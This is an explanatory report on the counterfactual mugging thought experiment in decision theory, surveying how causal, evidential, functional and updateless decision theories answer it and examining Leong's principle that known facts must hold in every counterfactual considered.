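# Counterfactual mugging and the principle that known facts must hold in every counterfactual considered

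## What is counterfactual mugging, and what does a reader need to know to discuss it?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A person must decide whether to hand over $100 and get nothing back, knowing that being willing to hand it over would have earned them $10,000 if a coin had landed the other way. Vladimir Nesov posted the problem on the discussion site LessWrong in 2009, and theorists have since used it as a test case on which theories of rational choice give different answers. The obvious reason for refusing is that the coin has already landed and the person knows how it landed.

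### The offer

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a being named Omega tells a person that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and that it is therefore asking for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given the person $10,000, but only if the person would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega can work out what a person would do in a situation that never arises. It is also perfectly honest and does not play on words, so the person can trust that the toss was fair and that the $10,000 was really on offer.

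The "counterfactual" in the title is the heads case, an imagined situation that did not happen. The request is called a "mugging" because that is how it looks to the person being asked.

Nesov adds several conditions, and each removes an easy reason to pay. Paying changes nothing else in the world. The deal is unique, and the person will never meet Omega again. The person also had no warning of the game before the coin fell, and so could not have made a binding promise about it. A commenter under the post offered a more everyday version, in which a neighbour, Bob, buys a $100 lottery ticket on behalf of an absent friend. The ticket has an even chance of winning $10,000, but it loses, and Bob asks the friend for the $100. Some readers were happy to repay Bob. One of them pointed out that the comparison fails because the friend has a long relationship with Bob and the $100 is partly an investment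 in it, whereas there is no such relationship with Omega.

Some authors put the request on heads and the reward on tails. In this report, Omega always asks for the $100 on tails and may pay the $10,000 on heads, even where the original source has them the other way round.

### Before the toss and after it

Nesov's case for paying takes the standpoint of someone who knows the terms and has not yet seen the coin. For a person who would pay, the expected gain is

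0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

A person who would refuse loses nothing on tails and receives nothing on heads, for an expected gain of $0.

| | Tails | Heads | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Would refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

After tails, only the first column of figures describes anything that can still happen, and there the comparison is −$100 against $0.

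Changing the numbers does little to remove the conflict. If the coin landed heads only one time in a hundred, a payer would still gain $1 on average. Omega need not be a perfect predictor either. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability *q*, for payers and refusers alike. The payer then expects $5,000 × *q* − $50 and the refuser $5,000 × (1 − *q*), so the payer does better whenever *q* is above 0.505, which is only slightly better than guessing. But however large the reward on heads, the payer still loses $100 on tails.

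Hardly anyone disputes that a person who learns of the game in advance should commit to paying. Nesov describes one way to do this, a contract with a third party under which the person forfeits $1,000 for refusing Omega. Refusing then costs more than the $100 Omega asks for, so anyone who has signed would pay. People disagree about what someone should do if they hear of the game only when it is too late to sign.

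The decision would also be easy if the game were repeated. Over a hundred rounds with about fifty heads, someone who always paid would receive about $500,000 and pay about $5,000. If Omega based its predictions on past behavior, each payment would help cause later rewards, so paying would be ordinary prudence.

The choice of earlier standpoint also matters. Another commenter invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Someone who might meet either being, and does not yet know which, has to weigh the two possibilities. With Nesov's amounts, being a payer is the better plan only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about one third. Nesov replied that the commitment covers only the situation described. That is a fair reading of the puzzle, which takes Omega's existence as given. But the figure of $4,950 is calculated from the standpoint of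 someone who knows the rules of the game but not how the coin landed, and the person in the story was never in that position.

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. If Omega's coin were a quantum device, a payer could say that the $100 was buying something real, because another version of the same person, in a heads branch, was collecting $10,000. In a postscript to the problem, Nesov removes this justification by stipulating that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches, and that the person does not care about the rest. The calculation made before the toss stays the same, because its probability of one-half now measures the person's ignorance of how the coin will land, and a deterministic coin is as hard to predict as any other.

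In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they regard as equivalent to counterfactual mugging but that does not need a figure as artificial as Omega. Alice draws a card, High or Low, and may show it to Bob, who understands how she thinks but cannot see her face. Bob then states his probability that the card is High, and Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. If she holds a Low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob will infer that any hidden card is High, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws High. That policy costs her 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob will say 50%, and she will lose 25 cents whichever card she holds. Alice with a Low card is therefore in the same position as the person who has seen tails, because hiding the card costs her 25 cents and the benefit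 comes only if she drew High, which she knows she did not.

### Where the problem came from

A commenter on Nesov's post noted an earlier, similar puzzle by Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described in 2007. Each day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a penny to a beggar. Easwaran found it very odd to give up the penny for the sake of a counterpart who meets the god. Von Korff answered that if this were the only way to get food, generous people would visibly prosper and generosity would spread. His answer depends on the meetings happening daily, a feature Nesov removed.

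In July 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, listed the problem among those he could not solve. He had no doubt that the agent should pay. An agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to pay, and he thought "yes" was the only answer it could consistently endorse. But he could explain this only informally, and had no general theory or algorithm that gave the answer. His own timeless decision theory, then unpublished, worked for several other puzzles about predictors. The difficulty in this one was that by the time Omega asks, he already knows the reward is not coming.

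### Two kinds of dependence

Any such algorithm must specify what depends on a decision. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) illustrate this with two calculators of the same make, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. Someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, and both show 7336. Nothing done to the calculator in Paris affects the one in Tokyo. Yet anyone who reads the answer in Paris knows what the display in Tokyo shows, because both results follow from the same sum.

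One thing depends causally on another if physically changing the second would change the first. The figures a clerk copies from the Paris display depend causally on that display. Two things are logically dependent if they follow from the same computation, even if neither causally affects the other, as with the two displays. Resemblance alone is not enough for either kind of dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one for the Paris office would leave the one in Tokyo pink.

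Omega's forecast and the person's answer resemble the two displays. Paying cannot change a forecast that Omega has already made. But the forecast and the answer both concern what this person does when asked for $100 after tails, so they must match if Omega is a perfect predictor.

Unlike the causal notion, this one can require us to suppose something logically impossible. A calculator can break, but 6288 + 1048 cannot equal anything except 7336. Similarly, if a person's decision procedure in fact yields "refuse" on a given input, it is logically impossible for that same procedure to yield "pay" on that input. Philosophers call the supposition that it does a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of reasoning about counterpossibles exists, and they consider this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory.

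### Four decision theories and their answers

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the action with the best effects, where "effects" means what the action physically causes. Once the coin has landed tails, paying causes the agent to lose $100 and brings no benefit, so the agent refuses.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by how welcome the news would be that one had taken them. EDT and CDT often recommend different actions, because an action can be good evidence of something it does not cause, but here both recommend refusing to pay. The person already knows that the coin landed tails and that no $10,000 is coming, so learning that they had paid would tell them only that they were $100 poorer.

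Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and recommends the output that would have the best results, counting every place where something depends on that function. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) had already drawn a similar contrast with CDT, saying that to imagine acting otherwise, one should vary the logical output of the decision algorithm and not just the physical output of the hardware running it. Omega's forecast depends on the same function, so a follower of FDT pays. Yudkowsky and Soares also defend paying in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if the driver predicts, with 99% accuracy, that the traveller will pay $1,000 once in town. Nesov's case requires more of the agent, who must pay Omega after receiving nothing,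 while the hitchhiker has at least had the ride.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which appeared within weeks of Yudkowsky's list and took counterfactual mugging as its first example. A follower of UDT picks the policy that looks best before any observation and sticks to it, where a policy assigns an action to each possible observation. (Dai's original version chose an output only for the input received. Choosing whole policies came later, but the difference has no effect here because there is only one decision to make.) Dai writes the problem as a short computer program in which the agent starts with $100. On tails, the program runs the agent's algorithm and deducts $100 if the output is "give". On heads, it runs Omega's predictor on the same algorithm and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give". An agent that has seen tails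 still gives each run a weight of one half. Giving leaves $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050, while keeping the money leaves $100 either way. The difference is Nesov's $4,950, so a follower of UDT pays.

Yudkowsky soon acknowledged in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of his open problems. But the solution had gaps. Dai did not specify the "mathematical intuition" that was supposed to judge how an agent's output bears on a prediction of that output. Demski and Garrabrant find UDT elegant but note that it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise.

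Recognising logical dependence does not settle whether an agent pays, because how its decision theory treats observations also matters. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates this from the kind of dependence a theory uses. An updateful theory takes the agent's observations as given when it evaluates options, and an updateless theory does not. The paper's test case is a game with two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor foresaw that the player, on seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Updateful versions of evidential, causal and functional decision theory all take both boxes, while updateless versions of all three leave the $1,000.

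The same reasoning applies to Omega, with seeing tails in place of seeing the full box. Someone following an updateless form of CDT pays, because their policy is one of the physical causes of Omega's forecast, and before the toss a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. Someone following a form of FDT that took tails as given would refuse, even though the forecast depends logically on their decision, because Omega gives no reward when the coin lands tails.

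## If the coin is known to have landed tails, why should heads matter?

An updateful agent refuses to pay Omega because it takes tails as given, and someone who had never heard of decision theory would probably refuse for the same reason. Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, leans towards paying but has stated this argument for refusing in a form that is hard to answer.

Leong accepts that someone who refuses to pay would have missed $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. The objection is that this loss is irrelevant to someone who knows the coin landed tails. To answer it, defenders of paying have to explain why a loss in a situation that did not happen should affect a decision in the situation that did.

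Appeals to results do not obviously help either. Newcomb's problem resembles the game with two transparent boxes, except that the player cannot see whether the box that may hold $1,000,000 is full. Yudkowsky defends leaving the $1,000 by arguing that rational agents should win, and the players who leave it go home with the million. Leong points out that someone who refuses to pay Omega can make the same argument, because among the people whom Omega asks for $100, those who refuse end up $100 richer than those who pay.

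### Support from the theory of dynamic choice

Economists and philosophers have had a similar argument about dynamic choice, meaning decisions that come in stages with chance events in between. The refuser's best support comes from the economist Peter Hammond, in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), who restated the argument in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992). He represents a problem as a tree *T*, with points where the person chooses, points where chance decides, and end points that each carry a consequence. A rule β specifies which choices are acceptable at every choice point of every tree. Now take any point *n* and cut away everything that does not lie ahead of it. What remains, *T*(*n*), is a decision problem in its own right. Hammond requires the rule to give the same advice at a later choice point *n*′ whether one looks at the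 whole tree or only at the remaining part:

β(*T*(*n*), *n*′) = β(*T*, *n*′).

He calls this condition almost tautological. A person who has reached *n* faces only what lies ahead, so earlier advice to choose differently does not bind them. If we keep only the part of Nesov's problem that follows tails, the choice is between losing $100 and losing nothing.

Hammond allows that if a person remembers resolving to act in a certain way, and thinks it matters whether they keep the resolution, then keeping or breaking it belongs among the consequences in the tree. This doesn't help the person Omega asks, who never resolved anything.

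With two further conditions, the requirement has a surprisingly strong implication. One is that only the available consequences matter, and not the shape of the tree. The other is that the rule must cover every logically possible finite tree. Hammond proves that a rule meeting all three conditions ranks gambles in a way that satisfies the independence condition. If *p*, *q* and *r* are gambles and α is a probability above zero, then

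α*p* + (1 − α)*r* is at least as good as α*q* + (1 − α)*r* exactly when *p* is at least as good as *q*.

So if one side of a coin leads to *r* whatever the person does, *r* should not affect the choice between *p* and *q* on the other side. Adding a continuity condition, which rules out abrupt changes as probabilities vary, gives the standard theory of maximising expected utility.

But this theorem does not show that one should refuse Omega. Hammond's trees give each end point a fixed consequence, whereas in counterfactual mugging the consequence on heads depends on what the person would do on tails. There is no common *r*, because payers get $10,000 on heads and refusers get nothing. The refuser can still argue, as Hammond does for the consistency condition, that a person at a given point faces only what lies ahead, but must defend this claim without the theorem.

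*Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2009) turns the same idea into a test. Suppose someone declines scones and must then choose between cake and ice cream. The paper calls their choice counterfactual if it depends on whether scones were ever on offer. A method of choice is "factual" if solving the whole problem and then looking at one part gives the same answer as solving that part alone. Maximising expected utility passes this test in ordinary decision trees, while many rival methods fail it. Omega's prediction makes even maximising expected money fail, because solving the whole game gives "pay" and solving the tails part alone gives "refuse".

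The main opposition to Hammond came from economists and philosophers who wanted to defend preferences that violate expected utility theory. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objected to treating the rest of the tree as if it had never existed. On Machina's view, a risk that someone has borne can go on affecting what they prefer, even if it did not come to pass. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, recounts Machina's best-known example, in which a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either child to have the treat, but thinks tossing a coin is fairer than picking one. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then asks for another, since his mother prefers tossing a coin to simply giving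 the treat to Abigail. If she considered only what lay ahead, she would have to agree, and the loser of the next toss could ask again. Instead, she gives the treat to Abigail because Benjamin has had his chance.

The example is persuasive, but a refuser can accept it. Whether Benjamin had a fair chance is a fact about what actually happened, and Hammond could include it among the consequences. Wakker, too, attributes the mother's preference to fairness rather than to her attitude to risk. The person Omega asks could argue the same way only if they valued having been exposed to a favourable gamble for its own sake, and the puzzle includes no such preference.

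The philosopher Edward McClennen's "resolute choice" comes closer to justifying payment. In Wakker's summary, a resolute chooser lists all the strategies available in the tree, works out the probabilities of the outcomes under each, picks the best, and follows it to the end. In Omega's game, this procedure recommends paying. But a resolute chooser surveys the tree at the start, while the person in Nesov's problem first hears of the game when it is nearly over. To pay, that person must keep to a plan they would have made, as updateless theories require.

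Wakker also describes a case that makes resolute choice look odd. Imagine someone who would rather have an even chance of X or Y than have either for certain. A coin decides which of two identical menus they will see, and they plan to take X from one and Y from the other. At the first menu, they take X and value it as highly as the mixture, because they would have taken Y from the other. A critic may call this a "vacuous promise" about an event that is known not to have occurred. Wakker replies that this complaint assumes that only the future matters, which resolute choosers deny. He is right, but resolute choosers assume the opposite, so neither side has given the other a reason to change its view. Wakker admits that resolute choice is also hard to apply, because in principle each decision depends on everything that might have happened earlier but did not. Machina suggests, though, that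 one may ignore possibilities from long ago once their influence has faded.

### Does an earlier self have any authority?

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden supports the refuser in a different way. He holds that what a person ought to believe at one time does not depend directly on what they believe at other times, and that their opinions about their own past and future beliefs should play the same role as their opinions about other people's beliefs. One of his arguments uses a teletransporter that destroys a traveller in New York and creates an exact duplicate in each of two other cities. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original traveller, but Hedden thinks we can tell what each duplicate ought to believe from its evidence without settling that question.

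Hedden has to answer a familiar argument that beliefs must fit together over time. Someone whose beliefs shift in the wrong way may accept one bet today and another tomorrow that together guarantee a loss. Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Likewise, the earlier and later selves each choose sensibly given their beliefs, and neither is irrational even though the joint result is bad.

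Hedden's paper is about belief, but DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* applies the idea to updateless choice. If an earlier self can bind a later one, it should, and no special decision theory is needed to explain why the later self complies. But merely intending the later self to act in some way does not bind it, just as endorsing a social norm does not oblige other people to follow it. DiGiovanni illustrates this with Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose the traveller's mother cares about the traveller's survival as much as the traveller does. She meets them in town after the rescue, and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. It is hard to see why she should. DiGiovanni thinks the traveller in town is in much the same position as the mother. The person facing Omega has even less reason to comply, because no earlier self formed an intention about the game.

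Podgorski disputes Hedden's starting point in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, arguing that some norms of rationality govern processes, such as a stretch of reasoning, and so apply across time. Hedden answered that such norms might exist, but only if they derived from more basic requirements on what a person thinks at each moment. On Podgorski's view, it might be irrational to abandon a sound line of reasoning halfway through, but the view has less bearing on someone who had not begun to think about Omega before the coin fell.

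### Four replies to the refuser

The most common reply is that the person would have committed to paying if they had known about the game in advance. Leong agrees, but the person did not know and did not commit, so defenders of paying must explain why the person should act as if they had. Newcomb's problem differs because a player who acts as though committed to leaving the $1,000 discovers that the predictor foresaw it, and finds the million. On tails, someone who acts as though uncommitted discovers that they were uncommitted, and keeps their $100.

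*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to make such choices easier to accept by describing them as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. That works well for someone who once made a plan, but the past self in Nesov's problem never had a wish about Omega. One can work out what it would have wished, but the dispute is about whether a wish that nobody ever had should carry any weight.

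A related defence changes the question to which decision theory one would build into an AI. The LessWrong commenter cousin_it finds this a useful way to think, because people might copy such a system or inspect its code. A programmer who writes the code before the toss should make the system pay, since the coin may still land heads. But as Leong notes, the mugging might have been set up before anyone built the AI. A programmer who already knew the coin had landed tails would face the same problem as the person Omega asks.

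Others reply that payers do better on average. Leong calls this argument circular. It is meant to show that one should take the heads case into account when deciding, but the average it relies on already includes that case. Someone who thinks heads is irrelevant will not accept an average that gives it half the weight. An experiment would not settle the matter either. If we ran the game with many players, the payers would come out ahead among everyone who entered, but the refusers would come out ahead among those who saw tails. We would have to decide which comparison mattered before looking at the results.

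A person might also pay because they care about the version of themselves who would have seen heads. Such a person has a reason to pay, but Leong asks why anyone must have this concern. If counterfactual situations are only part of how we think about the world, the other self is not there to benefit. And even if they are real in some sense, we can imagine an agent that does not care about them. Leong describes one that cares only about the selves it could still turn out to be, given what it knows, and sees nothing inconsistent in its values. Cousin_it did not claim to derive concern for other selves from the values of an agent that has none, and thought the demand impossible to meet. (If the person might be a simulation that Omega is running to make its forecast, the self who benefits could be real, but that changes what the person knows.)

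The reply from uncertainty is more practical. Leong observes that even a 1 in 50 chance that the case for refusing is mistaken would be enough to justify paying. With Nesov's amounts, this is almost exactly the break-even point. Let *p* be the probability that the right way to value paying is by its average before the toss, $4,950, and suppose that otherwise paying is simply a loss of $100. Then paying is worth

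$4,950 × *p* − $100 × (1 − *p*),

which is positive when *p* is above 100/5,050, or about 1.98%. The calculation assumes that a dollar has the same importance on both views, so that one can add up their verdicts, and it is sensitive to the stakes. If Omega offered $1,000 on heads instead of $10,000, the threshold would rise to about 18%. Leong accepts that this may be good advice for someone who actually meets Omega. It cannot tell us whether heads matters, because it works by leaving that question open and hedging.

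### Judging ways of reasoning from now

Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, offered a more ambitious defence of paying and debated it with Leong at length. Demski starts from the idea that people discuss decision theory partly to work out how they would like to make decisions in future. Someone who considers counterfactual mugging before meeting Omega can see that it would be better to be someone who pays. Seeing this does not commit them to paying, but it counts against a way of reasoning if that reasoning would have them wish in advance to pay and then refuse when the time came.

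Demski compares two shoppers. One sets out for the grocery store, learns that it is closed, and goes home, which is a sensible response to new information. The other decides before leaving to go even if the store is closed, then learns that it is closed and goes home anyway. The second shopper had already allowed for the news, so it cannot explain the change of mind. Demski thinks CDT does the same in counterfactual mugging. Before the toss, it recommends paying if the coin lands tails. After the coin lands tails, it recommends refusing, even though its earlier recommendation was for exactly this case.

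One might answer that the person could rethink the matter when Omega asks, and would know better by then. Demski asks what principles they would use to rethink it. Some principles would lead them to refuse to pay, but those principles look mistaken to them now because adopting them has a lower expected value. He is saying that people should compare ways of reasoning by how well they can expect each to do, given what they know now. This doesn't mean they should always reason in whatever way protects their present opinions.

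The last phrase matters because Demski thinks that other standards are circular. If followers of EDT ask which way of choosing will look best by EDT's standard in each future situation, they will conclude that they should keep following EDT, and followers of any theory can endorse it in this way. If they instead ask which way of choosing has the highest expected value from their present position, they will favour one that pays Omega, and so will followers of CDT. They would not switch back after seeing tails, because by then they would be reasoning in the new way and would conclude that they should pay. Demski adds that highly capable agents would change themselves to act as they would have committed to act, so understanding such agents requires studying this kind of reasoning.

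Considering the choice before meeting Omega avoids the circularity Leong found in the argument from averages. A person who has not yet met Omega does not know how the coin will land, so both sides count even by an updateful standard. Leong accepts the conclusion for future muggings but thinks this reasoning does not explain a mugging that is already under way, when the person has had no chance to think about it beforehand. Demski replied that the problem description includes both heads and tails, so considering tails alone means considering a different problem. Leong answered that the description includes heads only as something that might have happened, and that whether such things matter is what they were arguing about.

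When pressed on the single case, Demski doubted that it makes sense to judge an agent that appears from nowhere, faces one decision and vanishes. Real agents learn, he argued, and they may reasonably refuse a few muggings before the pattern becomes clear, but they should not refuse for ever. He conceded that refusing is reasonable in a pure one-off case, but said that any other behaviour is too, because the agent has had no opportunity to learn. Leong thought this sounded very much like permission to refuse. Demski's argument gives anyone who thinks about the puzzle beforehand, as its readers do, a strong reason to become someone who pays. It gives a much weaker reason to the person Nesov described, who hears of the game only after the coin has landed.

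Demski also warned that many parts of his argument fail for bounded reasoners, meaning those with limited time and ability to think, and he considered this a significant qualification. The example of the two shoppers, for example, assumes that the shopper properly considered the possibility of a closed store before setting out. A bounded reasoner cannot consider every possibility in advance, and when one of them arises, they may reverse an earlier opinion because they have finally thought about it carefully. Their change of mind is then no longer a sign of bad principles. Demski still believed that paying was right, for something like the reasons he had given, but he had become pessimistic about theories like UDT for agents that are part of the world they reason about.

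### The side bet

Cousin_it proposed an argument that does not rely on averages. Suppose that before the toss, each person can bet on Omega's coin at even odds. A refuser bets X on heads, where X may be zero. A payer can bet X − $5,050 on heads, with a negative amount meaning a bet on tails.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuser's bet | +X | −X |
| Payer's bet | X − $5,050 | $5,050 − X |
| Payer's dealings with Omega | +$10,000 | −$100 |
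| Payer's total | X + $4,950 | −X + $4,950 |

The payer finishes $4,950 ahead of the refuser whichever way the coin lands. For example, if the refuser does not bet, the payer bets $5,050 on tails and has $4,950 either way. The refuser cannot bet in a way that puts them ahead on both heads and tails. To finish ahead on heads, they would have to bet at least $10,000 more on heads than the payer does, and they would then finish at least $9,900 behind on tails.

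This argument is attractive because the payer is better off on tails, the only side the refuser thinks relevant. Leong replied that the argument changes the problem, because if the person in Nesov's story had known about the game early enough to bet, they could simply have committed to paying.

Even if we allow the bet, paying does not leave the payer better off on tails. After the coin lands tails and the bet pays out, the person has $5,050 if they refuse Omega and $4,950 if they pay. Being a payer does make the bet safe, because Omega's $10,000 covers the loss on heads, while a refuser who bet $5,050 on tails would have nothing to cover it. So the bet shows that, before the toss, a willingness to pay is worth a certain $4,950 and not merely an average of $4,950. Someone who shares Hedden's view can reply that the argument evaluates a bet made at one time together with a payment made at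 another, while the person Omega asks is choosing only the payment. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) also questions the general inference from doing badly over a series of choices to being irrational. It argues that this inference fails as a case against people who let what might have happened affect how they value what did happen. Refusers could raise the same doubt, though the paper was defending people on the other side of the dispute.

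## What exactly does the principle about known facts say?

The argument for refusing is that heads no longer matters once the person knows that the coin landed tails. In a comment under the post *The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong generalized this into a rule called Principle F: if we know some fact F about the world before we make a decision, then "F must be true in every counterfactual we construct" for that decision.

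A counterfactual here is the situation a person imagines to judge an option. Someone choosing between the bus and the train on a Sunday imagines both journeys under the Sunday timetable. Even if trains run every five minutes on weekdays, that is no reason to take the train on Sunday.

Leong gave the principle only in words. To restate it in symbols, let K be the set of facts the person knows before choosing, and let C(*a*) be the situation they imagine for option *a*. Then

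for every F in K and every option *a*, F is true in C(*a*).

If the person is unsure how option *a* would turn out, C(*a*) is a range of situations, each with a probability, and F must be true in all of them.

The principle matters only for options the person does not take. Statisticians who study causes usually assume that setting something to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, calls this property consistency. Under this assumption, the counterfactual for the option the person actually takes is the actual world, where everything they know is already true. So for someone who is going to refuse to pay Omega, the principle restricts only the counterfactual in which they pay.

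### From the principle to refusal

The argument for refusing now takes four steps.

1. The person knows that the coin landed tails, so this fact is in K.
2. By Principle F, the coin lands tails in both C(pay) and C(refuse).
3. The person also knows the rules, under which Omega hands over $10,000 only on heads. Neither situation therefore includes a reward.
4. Nesov stipulates that the person's answer changes nothing else, so the two situations differ only in who has the $100.

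Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so a person who wants more money should refuse. The size of the reward and the chance of heads don't affect this. A refuser can agree that payers gain an average of $4,950, as calculated before the toss. That average is positive only because of the $10,000 on heads, and the principle excludes situations in which the coin landed heads.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reasons in much the same way about someone who can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because a blackmailer would probably have left alone the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz answers that the blackmail is already happening, so the victim can't choose to avoid it. He also concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Principle F can't settle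 the dispute from neutral premises either. It usefully makes explicit the premise behind refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging, but it gives no independent reason to accept that premise.

### The same idea in standard theories

Principle F may look like an invention for this one puzzle, but the usual decision theories already contain a version of it. MacDermott and colleagues write the value of an option *d* under CDT as

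E[U | do(D = *d*), Obs = *obs*]

and under EDT as

E[U | D = *d*, Obs = *obs*].

E is the expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. U is utility, or how good a result is for the agent, which we can measure here in dollars. D is the decision, and *d* is one of the options, such as paying. Obs is what the agent gets to observe before deciding, and *obs* is what it did observe. The vertical bar means "given", so the agent calculates the average assuming that everything to the right of the bar is true.

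The formulas differ only in how they treat the decision. EDT adds it to the agent's information like any other news. In CDT, do(D = *d*) means that something outside the system sets the decision to *d*. Sjölander explains the operation using models in which each variable has an equation listing its causes. To intervene on the decision, one deletes its equation and replaces the decision with *d* in the other equations. This can change the decision's consequences but not its causes.

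Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a well-known case in which this matters. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer. Everyone else has a 1% chance. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, because intervening on the decision doesn't change the chance of having the lesion.

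If the agent first sees a scan showing that it has the lesion, both formulas include this observation, and the risk of cancer is 99% whether or not it smokes. Smoking is then worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, and abstaining is worth $10,000. Both theories recommend smoking, because the observation settles the point they disagreed on.

Likewise, when Omega asks for the money, the observation is "tails", and both formulas give −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. Conditioning on an observation gives it a probability of 1 under every option, as Principle F requires of a known fact. Updateless theories leave out the Obs term, so a policy of paying is still worth $4,950 under them.

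Expected utility alone does not require an agent to condition in this way. Sjölander's definitions of EDT and CDT refer to the agent's own model of the world and have no separate term for observations, so anything the agent has observed would have to be part of that model. If the model includes the fact that the coin landed tails, the agent refuses to pay.

### Three claims that sound similar

Principle F does not follow from the rule that one should update one's beliefs on the evidence, although people sometimes defend it by appealing to less controversial rules like this one. Someone who pays Omega can be certain that the coin landed tails. Suppose that after the person sees tails, a bystander offers them a ticket for 99 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. A follower of UDT will buy it, because a policy of buying the ticket after tails and declining it after heads makes a cent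 on tails and loses nothing on heads. On this bet, the follower of UDT acts like someone who is certain of tails. Those who pay Omega and those who refuse disagree about which situations to compare when choosing, and a rule about belief does not settle that.

The principle is also distinct from the view that only actual outcomes have value, and a person can hold either without the other. A follower of UDT may value only money that people really receive and still average over heads and tails. Someone could also accept Principle F and pay. In C(pay), the coin landed tails and the person is $100 poorer, but it is also true that they would have received $10,000 on heads. If they value that fact at more than $100, paying is the better option, and they have considered only counterfactuals in which the coin landed tails.

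Such preferences can be coherent, even if they are unusual. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that preferences about what would have happened can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for describing someone as maximising expected utility. It does this by counting what would have happened under each possible decision as part of the outcome. Ordinary utilities, which ignore what would have happened, require an additional axiom. The derivation of refusal therefore assumes, in addition to Principle F, that the person cares only about the money they end up with. Nesov's puzzle suggests this assumption.

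Finally, there is the advice to ignore sunk costs, which are costs already paid that cannot be recovered. Suppose someone buys an $80 theatre ticket and then falls ill. Staying home would be worth $30 to them, and going to the play would be worth $10. If they count the ticket price, staying home comes to −$50 and going comes to −$70. The $80 is subtracted from both, so leaving it out does not change the ranking.

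Omega's reward does not cancel out, because a payer would have received it on heads and a refuser would not. Principle F removes it from the calculation by ruling out heads, which is a much stronger step than ignoring a cost that is the same for every option. Defenders of paying can therefore tell the theatregoer to stay at home without contradicting themselves.

### What the principle leaves open

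Principle F applies only to known facts. It gives no guidance on whether unknown facts should stay the same from one option to another, and in some problems the answer depends entirely on that.

Principle F does not settle Newcomb's problem, for example, because the player cannot see whether the closed box contains $1,000,000. If the player assigns the same probability *p* to the money being there under both options, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever *p* is. If the player instead lets the contents vary with the choice, as they would with a 99% accurate predictor, taking only the closed box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. Both ways of imagining the options are consistent with everything the player knows, so the principle rules out neither.

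The same gap appears when we ask what a person who has seen tails would have done on heads. In Nesov's problem this makes no difference, because Omega asks for nothing on heads. But Leong stated the principle while discussing a puzzle in which Omega makes the same kind of offer on both sides of the coin, so the reward on one side depends on what the person would do on the other. To derive refusal there, one needs a further assumption of independence. If H is what the person would do on heads, then

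H is the same in C(pay) and C(refuse).

Leong was inclined to accept that the choices after heads and after tails are independent, but came to see that this was a separate assumption. The opposing commenter thought it unreasonable, because a person who reasons the same way in both cases will probably make the same choice each time. The fact that the coin landed tails doesn't establish independence, so that assumption needs its own defence.

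Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* proposes a different rule that would fill the gap. Under this rule, we judge an option by possible situations that match the actual world in every fact, known or unknown, that the decision does not causally affect. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the closed box stay the same whichever option the player considers, since the choice does not physically change them. What a person would have done on heads would also stay the same, if the decision on tails does not causally affect it.

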